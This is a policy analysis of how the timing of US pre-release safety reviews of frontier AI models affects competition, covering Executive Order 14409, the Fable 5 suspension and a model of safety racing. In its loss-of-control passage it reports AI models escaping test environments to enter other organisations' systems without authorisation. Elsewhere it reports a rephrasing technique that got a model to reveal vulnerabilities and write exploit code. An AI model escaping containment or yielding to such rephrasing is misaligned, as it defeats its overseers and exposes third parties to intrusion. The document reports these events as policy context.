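# Setting the timing of pre-release safety reviews of frontier AI models without favouring particular firms

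## What pre-release reviews are and why their timing affects competition

A pre-release review is an examination of an AI model's safeguards and dangerous capabilities, carried out by a government or an evaluator it appoints before the developer releases the model to the public. The reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. This category shifts as the technology advances, and the Center for American Progress calls it "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The United States has run these reviews by voluntary agreement since 2024. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which limited each review to 30 days.

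While officials hold a model for review, its developer usually earns nothing from it, and a rival may release something comparable. The industry had some experience of this in June 2026, when government intervention took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a preview. A rule about how long officials may keep a model therefore affects which company reaches customers first, intentionally or not.

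### The hazards and the firms

The risk of cyberattacks prompted the American order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had hacking abilities that the Center for American Progress describes as a breakthrough. The White House began drafting the order soon after. OpenAI has since released Astra, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

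With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one way an evaluator might test for it. Scale AI worked with the government's testing centre on DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated chemistry questions, each of which could be asked for a good or a bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. A chemistry score is only indirect evidence about weapons, because someone who can answer a question about synthesis is still a long way from a working device.

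Loss of control, where a model acts outside what its developer or user intended, used to be the most speculative of the three, but it has become less so. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Because all of these incidents happened during testing, they are a problem for any scheme that assumes danger begins at public release.

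Pre-release reviews require the model itself, and not just the developer's own test results, partly because tests become less reliable as they circulate. Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, roughly like a pupil who has seen the exam paper, so a government needs questions that are new to every model. To keep those questions private, the government or someone it trusts has to put them to the model directly. That requires access, and providing it before release takes days out of the developer's schedule.

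Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, outside the American system. With only six or eight competitors, delaying one company's review can affect the whole market, unlike a slow food-safety inspection at a single bakery. The delayed company's main rivals may be days from releasing their own models.

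### What competitive neutrality could require

Competitive neutrality is the principle that a rule should not advantage or disadvantage a firm for reasons unrelated to the rule's purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on it in 2021. Under the Recommendation, a neutral state gives all enterprises the same competitive conditions, whether it is acting as an owner, a regulator or a participant in the market. Much of the OECD's concern was with state-owned companies that compete against private ones. The leading American AI developers are all private, so the part about regulation is the relevant one.

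The US Federal Communications Commission adopted a narrower version of this principle in 1997, when it wrote rules for universal service, the programme that subsidises telephone service where it is costly to provide or customers cannot afford it. The Commission said the support rules should not unfairly help or hurt one provider against another, or one technology against another. The word "unfairly" matters because some differences in treatment follow from the subsidy's purpose. A subsidy that pays more to a carrier serving a mountain county treats carriers differently, but that alone does not make it biased.

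A neutral review schedule could be one that gives every model the same number of days, treats equally risky models equally, or leaves the order of release unchanged. People who argue about fairness often switch between these meanings, and simple arithmetic shows how much they differ.

Suppose developer A would be ready to release on day 0 and developer B on day 12. A's lead, the number of days between its release and B's release of a comparable model, is 12. If each review starts when the model is ready, then:

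A's lead after review = A's lead before review + B's review days − A's review days

Reviews change the lead between two reviewed firms only when their review times differ. If both models spend 30 days with the government, A releases on day 30 and B on day 42, so A keeps its 12-day lead. The lead would be the same if both reviews took 14 days or 90, though both firms would lose ground to anyone who skipped the review. If A's review takes 30 days and B's takes 8, A's lead becomes 12 + 8 − 30 = −10 days, meaning B releases ten days before A.

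The simplest reading is equal days, where every covered model waits the same number of days. As the formula shows, this preserves the lead, and it is easy to check. However, a model with no significant dangerous capabilities would wait as long as one that can hack into a power station, which is hard to justify given the purpose of the review.

Under equal treatment of equal risk, models should get different scrutiny only if they pose different dangers. By this standard, 30 days for A and 8 for B is neutral if A's model is that much more dangerous, even though B overtakes A as a result. This reading seems closest to the Commission's "unfairly". It is also much harder to apply, because the reviewer has to measure risk well enough to defend the 22-day difference to a company that has just lost its lead.

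Preserving the order of release would mean that the company that would have released first without the review still releases first with it. In the example, officials would have to hold B's model for at least ten days after finishing its review, only because they were still reviewing A's. It is difficult to see how a safety rule could justify this delay, which would keep A first without making anyone safer. Still, companies that complain of an unfair review often mean that it changed the order of release, and such a change deserves attention. A reversal shows that the review times differed by more than the original lead, and someone should be able to explain why.

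The two serious options are to review every model for the same number of days or to treat equally risky models equally. The second is better in principle, but how far a government can achieve it depends on what its reviewers can measure and who can see the measurements.

### The voluntary agreements and the June order

The American testing body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release, but did not specify a number of days. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 more large technology firms agreed to share models for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with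 US government*. By late October 2026 the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, put a second and more formal layer on top. Section 3 has three parts that matter here.

Under section 3(a), officials develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capability, a model that gave a novice real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

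Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government may have access for up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to give the model to those partners.

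The 30 days in that clause end at release to the partners, and public release comes later. The order does not specify the gap between the two, so a developer that complies still cannot work out from the text when it may start selling. "Up to" makes 30 days a maximum and sets no minimum, so A's 30 days and B's 8 in the example above would both comply. The clause describes a period of access. It contains no test that a model passes or fails and does not require officials to reach a conclusion, so the end of the period has no set consequence.

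Section 3(c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Even so, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should account for a government access period of up to 30 days.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed to cut that to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 with technology executives present, but he cancelled. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. Twelve days later he signed the 30-day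 version without a ceremony. The 14-, 30- and 90-day periods look more like negotiating positions than estimates of how long the tests take, so 30 days should probably not be treated as a technical finding.

In the other substantive change BGR noticed, the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. CAISI, which has the longest record of testing these models, is part of the Commerce Department, so it has a consulting role in the new process, while the security agencies lead it.

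### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the administration presented the framework to invited companies at the White House, with no plan to publish the text. Critics soon argued that such secrecy gives incumbents an advantage.

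Outsiders therefore rely on accounts from people who were briefed. The fullest, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) from the day of the meetings, describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt for now. The government review before release lasts 30 days, during which the model is kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who has used it. Various administration officials take part, and no single office is in charge.

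Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for testers, because results from an unfinished model may not hold for the finished one. But it costs developers more than an earlier review would, because the product is nearly ready to sell and they have little opportunity to use the waiting time for training.

Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but it is unclear what they thought they had agreed to. The White House let nobody scan or photograph the document, so a month later Axios found participants relying on memory. Its sources said basic matters were still open: how a company should approach the government, who reviews the models or has access to them, and how to define a covered model. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know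 what I mean". Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. That may explain why firms with an existing relationship to the testers could accept the vagueness, which would be harder for a newcomer.

This vagueness makes it hard for companies to check whether the scheme is neutral. A company cannot know whether it was given the same number of review days as its competitors unless it knows which models are in the scheme, and it cannot argue about whether its model is as risky as theirs when the benchmark is classified and the threshold is unpublished.

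### Changes since August

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, reviewed its gaps. Separately, on September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. According to Mascellino, the two-page text says each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of these. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

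In early October, Trump announced an AI "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In December, the force agreed deadlines with six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

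These dates set when a company must hire an auditor, but not when the auditor must finish, and none is tied to a particular model. A company could meet every deadline and release a new model the next morning, or wait three months for its auditor's opinion. The accord has added a second set of examiners but no time limit for their reviews, so the 30 days in the June order remain the only limit in the American arrangement on how long a review may take.

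### Whether anyone can block a release

The table sets the American texts beside the main alternative that their critics have put to Congress.

| Arrangement or proposal | Who reviews | Which models | How many days | Can release be blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | CAISI | Major new models of the firms that signed | No figure in the 2024 announcement | No; voluntary |
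| Draft order, May 2026 (never signed) | Federal government | Covered models | Up to 90 | No; described as voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal government; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30, ending at release to trusted partners | No; section 3(c) rules out reading it as a licence |
| August 2026 framework, as reported | Various administration officials | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | 30 | No formal power; voluntary |
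| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors whom the companies hire | Frontier models of the six signatories | None | No |
| Center for American Progress proposal | Left to Congress | Frontier models, including open-weight ones | None | Yes, temporarily, with disclosure and access to the courts |

People disagree most about the last column. On paper, nobody in Washington can use a review to stop a release. A contributor to the legal forum Just Security argued that the order could hardly have created such a power, since a permit system needs either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly thwart any attempt to run one without. Some people wanted such a statute. According to another Just Security article, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated vetting models in the spring "just like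 an FDA drug", which the agency can refuse to approve.

The Center for American Progress reads the same months differently. In its view, the June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI turned a voluntary framework into "de facto licensing", because every developer has now seen what the government can do with export controls, a power unrelated to section 3. But OpenAI said it would comply within days of the order, a week before the export controls (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), so fear of sanctions cannot fully explain cooperation. The think tank also openly opposes this administration, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It regards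 two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

Just Security's contributor is right that section 3 confers no power to refuse, and the think tank is right that a company deciding whether to release on day 31 will consider more than section 3. For a firm that believes it has been treated worse than a rival, the informal arrangement may well be worse than a licensing statute, because a statute would normally come with a written decision and a right of appeal. Executive Order 14409 ends with the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. If officials kept one developer's model for 30 days and a competitor's similar model for 8, the first developer could not rely on the order itself to challenge the difference.

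## Working out what a delay costs and who gains

The formula above gives a firm's lead after review as its original lead plus its rival's review days minus its own. Converting that lead into money requires an estimate of what each day of it is worth. Developers do not publish one, so every number in this example is invented. Firm A has a frontier model ready on day 0, and firm B has a comparable model ready on day 40. The firm with the best available model wins $20 million of new business a day, and if the two models are equally good, the firms split it. Without a review, A has the best model for 40 days, so its lead is worth $800 million.

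Now suppose officials spend 90 days on A's model and 30 on B's. B releases on day 70 (40 + 30) and A on day 90, so A goes from 40 days ahead to 20 days behind. At $20 million a day, that 60-day swing comes to $1.2 billion.

| Review days for A | Review days for B | A releases | B releases | Who is first | Worth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Day 0 | Day 40 | A, by 40 days | $800 million to A |
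| 30 | 30 | Day 30 | Day 70 | A, by 40 days | $800 million to A |
| 90 | 90 | Day 90 | Day 130 | A, by 40 days | $800 million to A |
| 70 | 30 | Day 70 | Day 70 | Neither | Nothing |
| 90 | 30 | Day 90 | Day 70 | B, by 20 days | $400 million to B |

The swing equals the daily value multiplied by the difference in review days, so A's original lead doesn't affect it. If A had started 100 days ahead, the same two reviews would have cut its lead to 40 days. Keeping first place would have drawn less attention than being overtaken, but A would still have lost the same $1.2 billion against B.

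The $1.2 billion is A's loss relative to B, not a sum that B receives. The first 90 days bring $1.8 billion of new business. Without reviews, A would win $1.3 billion of it (everything for 40 days, then half for 50) and B would win $500 million. With reviews, A wins nothing and B wins $400 million in the 20 days it has to itself. B therefore overtakes A but still earns $100 million less than it would without reviews. The other $1.4 billion goes to the maker of the best older model during the 70 days when neither new model is on sale.

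If a third firm makes that older model, that firm gains most from the reviews. If B makes it, B earns the whole $1.8 billion. If A makes it, A earns $1.4 billion, slightly more than it would have earned without reviews, because B's wait keeps A's old model in the lead for longer. A company that already leads when a review scheme begins therefore stands to lose much less from long reviews than a challenger does.

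### Relaxing the assumptions

The A and B example assumes that every new customer buys the best model, but real customers also consider price. Ramp, a payments company, can see what tens of thousands of American firms spend on AI. Its lead economist called Fable 5 the best model ever to reach the market, yet Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that a month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. If only a quarter of new business in the example follows the best model, a day's lead is worth $5 million and the swing falls from $1.2 billion to $300 million.

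Many customers also use several models at once. OpenRouter, for instance, lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection, so switching supplier can take minutes. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese open-source models went from a small fraction of the service's usage in March 2026 to more than half within months. Where customers switch this easily, A's 40-day lead brings in 40 days of sales and little afterwards.

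Switching costs have the opposite effect. A bank that has built software around one model, trained its staff on it and signed a two-year contract will probably not leave when a slightly better model appears. The value of a day therefore depends on how long customers stay. If the $20 million figure assumes that a new customer pays for two years, but customers leave after six months, a day is worth $5 million. If, as assumed earlier, only a quarter of business follows the best model, a day is worth $1.25 million and the 60-day swing is worth $75 million, one-sixteenth of the original figure. Neither change seems far-fetched, so any estimate of what a delay costs should state both assumptions.

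A lead can also end early because a third company releases a better model. Suppose firm C releases a model on day 80 that beats both A's and B's. Without reviews, A would have won $1.2 billion by then, $800 million of it alone and $400 million while sharing the market with B. With a 90-day review, A releases its model ten days after C and wins nothing. When models go out of date quickly, the benefit of being early doesn't last as long, but a given delay also takes up more of a model's useful life. People who say leads are too brief to worry about tend to mention only the first effect.

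### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, the US government delayed two leading developers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, working with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers.

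At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

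The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. According to Fortune (2026), they found that simply rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it repeated the tests on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. If that is right, keeping Fable off the market did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

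The administration justified the order on national security grounds, saying that hostile actors might get around the model's safeguards. Politico reported that officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale on July 1, after about 19 days.

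The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the administration's own executive order, signed four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any power of preclearance. On June 12, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It had also said that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. By June 30, it was asking for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers".

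On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials which partners were taking part. Kundu, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, calls the request a directive, so accounts differ on how much choice the company had. The stated concern was again national security. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. General release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

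The lead formula requires two comparable models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were close on at least one test. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* lists scores of 88.8% for Sol and 88.0% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model carries out coding tasks through typed commands. Terra, OpenAI's mid-priced version, matched Fable 5 at 84.3%.

If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, Anthropic would have had a 17-day lead without the interventions. GPT-5.6's 13-day delay added to that lead and Fable's 19 days off the market reduced it, leaving 17 + 13 − 19 = 11 days. This matches the time Fable had the market to itself, from June 9 to June 12 and from July 1 to July 9. Together, the two interventions reduced Anthropic's lead over its main rival by six days.

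If officials had held only Fable, the result would have been 17 + 0 − 19 = −2 days, putting OpenAI two days ahead. Whatever the government's reasons, holding GPT-5.6 restored most of the lead that the first intervention had removed. It also delayed OpenAI's general sales by 13 days, and customers of both companies waited longer for the better models.

### What the delays did to revenue

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable, and has since rebounded. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Hammond gives no figure for June, so the size of the dip in growth has to be estimated.

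Fable's share of sales after it came back gives a rough estimate of what it would have earned in the 19 days it was unavailable. If Fable had made up 11.4% of Anthropic's revenue in June, it would have brought in about $15 million a day at May's revenue or $20 million a day at July's, for a total of $280 million to $390 million. The $20 million happens to match the invented daily figure, but it includes all sales of one model, while the invented figure includes only new business.

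The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also makes. Others could turn to GPT-5.5, which The Next Web lists at half Fable's price per million input tokens. In terms of the A and B example, Anthropic was partly its own incumbent, so it kept some of the business that Fable would have won. But the estimate leaves out any customers who gave up on Anthropic altogether.

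Few seem to have done so. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April, Ramp's monthly count of firms that pay for AI had Anthropic at 34.4% of businesses and OpenAI at 32.3%. In July the figures were 43.5% and 39.7%. Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points that month, so its June share was about 42.4%. If Ramp counted the same way throughout, Anthropic added about eight points between April and June despite the suspension. However, the count can miss a drop in use, because a firm that stopped using Fable in June but kept a $20 subscription still counts as a customer.

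The effect of OpenAI's 13-day delay is even harder to see in its revenue figures. By late August, its annualised revenue had grown by 35% in the quarter, to more than $40 billion, and Hammond's sources attributed much of the growth to the July launch of GPT-5.6. The share of firms paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points in July, which suggests that most of the growth came from existing customers spending more. They appear to have waited for the new model. We can't tell from these figures what OpenAI would have earned with an earlier launch, but the release succeeded despite the delay.

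Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from July to September, and the company returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the quarter's growth at 45% and offers explanations for the weaker results other than the June suspension: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable's data-retention rule put buyers off. Ramp's economist also blamed that rule, and Hammond says that the Trump administration imposed it. But Anthropic said on June 12 that keeping customer data for 30 days was its own decision, made for security reasons when it launched Fable. If so, the sales lost because of the rule are a cost of Anthropic's safeguards and do not belong in an estimate of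 what the suspension cost.

Investors might have worried less about the current suspension than about the next one. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to measure this. The suspension barely changed its central forecast, a stock-market listing in late 2026 at about $1.1 trillion, but raised the estimated chance of much worse outcomes. Most of that increase disappeared once the government lifted the suspension. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast's middle estimate.

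Anthropic's measurable loss therefore looks like a few hundred million dollars at most, or around 3% of its second-quarter revenue if Mowshowitz's growth rate is right. But OpenAI's new model was unavailable to most customers for the entire suspension. The 19-day suspension could have cost Anthropic far more if a strong new rival had been on general sale.

### A delay before launch and a withdrawal after it

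The formula counts 19 days off the market the same as 19 days of waiting to enter it. That is correct for the lead, but a withdrawal does harm that a delay does not, because customers already depend on the model. Other companies have built it into their products, and when it disappears on a Friday evening they have to find and test a substitute. Even customers who come back may keep a second supplier.

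Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, so few companies can have built much on it. The June 2026 withdrawal probably cost about as little as a withdrawal can, which makes it a poor guide to the cost of withdrawing a model after six months, when thousands of firms might rely on it.

Withdrawals can also affect companies that were never subject to the order. Four days after the directive, Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. OpenAI did begin its release more cautiously ten days later, although at the government's request. A German manufacturer choosing a supplier in July would have known that the US government could cut off foreigners' access to an American model within hours.

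All this gives developers a reason to accept a somewhat longer review, if it makes a later withdrawal less likely. Extra review days pay for themselves when:

Fall in the chance of withdrawal × days of sales a withdrawal would cost > extra days of review

For instance, suppose that a withdrawal would cost a firm the equivalent of 60 days of sales, and that ten more days of testing would cut the chance of one from 25% to 5%. The extra testing saves 0.20 × 60 = 12 days of sales on average and gives up ten, so it is just worthwhile. These numbers are also invented, and the weakest assumption is the fall from 25% to 5%. Fable had been through thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, and officials still pulled it within days. More testing might have uncovered Amazon's technique, or it might have made no difference, because Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure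 of how serious a weakness must be before the government acts. Longer reviews will do little to prevent withdrawals until that threshold is defined.

### How long an early start lasts in mobile telephony

In most studies, firms that enter a market early end up with larger market shares. Much of this evidence is flawed because strong firms may choose to enter early, in which case their strength explains both the timing and the success. European mobile telephony in the 1990s offers a better test, because an operator could enter only when its government was selling a licence. That also makes it a reasonable parallel to a review that determines when a company may release a model.

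Bijwaard, Janssen and Maasland (2005), in *Early Mover Advantages*, followed 61 operators in 16 Western European countries from 1990 to 2004. They assumed that a new operator's share rises quickly at first and then levels off:

Market share after t months = final share × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here β is the speed at which the operator approaches its final share. The final share depends on the country, how concentrated the market is, and penetration (the percentage of the population that already has a mobile phone when the operator enters).

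Penetration mattered a great deal. In an average country with a few existing operators, a company that entered when 10% of people had a phone could expect to end up with 19.8% of the market, compared with 5.3% for one that entered at 70%. The effect grows as the market fills. By the same equation, entering at 20% instead of 10% lowers the expected final share by only about two percentage points, since most customers have yet to make their first choice. New subscribers were much easier to win than people who already had a phone, and for years anyone who changed operator also had to give up their phone number.

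Long-run market share also depended on the number of incumbents. An operator could expect 34% if it faced one and 15.4% if it faced three. Latecomers sometimes did well anyway. The Greek company Cosmote grew faster than any other entrant, probably helped by its parent, the former state telephone monopoly.

These gaps between entrants were often years long, whereas A's disadvantage in the invented example is 60 days. Suppose penetration is rising by two percentage points a month, so that a 60-day delay moves an operator's entry from 40% penetration to 44%. Under the equation, its expected final share would fall from 12.7% to 11.6%. The operator would permanently lose about a tenth of its business, which is serious for a two-month delay but far from ruinous.

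The study is limited because the Belgian operator Proximus commissioned the original research and supplied the data, which contain no prices. More importantly, the early-mover advantage seems to fade when the technology changes. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas studied 65 European mobile companies in 19 markets between 1998 and 2008 and found that a break between one generation of technology and the next reduced first movers' market share and profits. *Early Mover Advantages* covers a period when most people were buying their first phone, but AI customers see a new generation of models every few months. This suggests that the advantage of an early start should fade faster in AI than it did in mobile telephony.

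### How long frontier models stay ahead

The AI market supports this so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and had the industry's best-known product for years, but by April 2026 more of Ramp's business customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. By this measure, OpenAI lost its head start in about three and a half years, though a similar lead in telephony might have lasted decades.

Individual models lose their lead much sooner, though how soon varies by test. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's scores passed those of Anthropic's June models within 17 days. Fable 5 had a larger lead on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety reported in July that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects, about twice as many as the next-best model, Opus 4.8. The best model completed 2.5% when the index appeared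 in October 2025. By the end of June, a buyer who wanted help with terminal commands had little reason to wait for Fable 5, but a buyer who wanted whole projects completed still had reason to wait.

Commercial leads can be shorter still, because a company's new models compete with its existing ones. Anthropic released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, on July 24, according to the software developer Simon Willison. By late August, businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Ramp puts cheaper open-source models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that each new top model should shift less market share than the last, as customers settle on one or two suppliers and care more about price.

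If he is right, a one-day lead will keep losing value, and modest differences in review times will matter less. Large differences would still matter at the pace of releases in 2026. If officials had held Fable 5 for 60 days from June 9 and delayed no other model, it would have gone on sale on August 8, about six weeks after GPT-5.6 and two weeks after Anthropic's own Opus 5.

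## How review timing can reward or discourage racing

Racing means cutting safety work to be ready, or to file for review, before a rival. If a day's lead is worth millions of dollars, a developer can earn that much by skipping a day of safety work. A review period may discourage racing, leave it as profitable as before, or give firms an earlier date to race towards, depending on when the period starts and what the developer can do during it.

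### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where:

Score = c − s

Precautions slow a team down, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

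A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is roughly how much of the reward goes to whoever comes first.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e on average. Against that, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

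s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. A higher µ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. Doubling µ to 2 would make the two-team race completely safe.

The gap between the teams matters once they can see each other's capability. The strongest team always wins, but its safety level now equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of the possible precautions. In the two-team example the gap averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The paper's surprising result was that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another. Frontier AI in 2026 has few firms, but the gaps between them are small and they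 can read each other's test scores.

The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and share the market. The model is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how likely a disaster is.

### Adding a review period

The 2013 model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If the score is the date on which a team is ready, and the regulator makes every team wait 30 days after that date, the order of release stays the same, as the lead formula implies. Skipping a precaution still gains a team as much time on its rivals, so every team chooses the same s as it would without the wait. An equal wait does not change racing by itself, so any benefit has to come from what happens during the 30 days.

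Reviewers can lower the return on haste by sending careless models back for repairs. Let f be the share of the time saved by skimping that the review takes back. The score becomes c − (1 − f)s, and the same reasoning as before gives:

s = µ / ((1 − f) × e × n)

If the review takes back half the time, it has the same effect as doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about µ because the technology largely determines it, but a review that catches skipped work may be an exception. Under Executive Order 14409, though, officials have no formal power to send a model back, so f is probably small.

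A wait can also help if developers use it for safety work. Suppose half of all possible precautions fit into the review period. Skipping those saves no time, so no team has a reason to go below s = 0.5. This makes a large difference to five teams, which would otherwise have chosen 0.2, but none to two teams, which would have chosen 0.5 anyway and can now take the same precautions during the review instead of before it.

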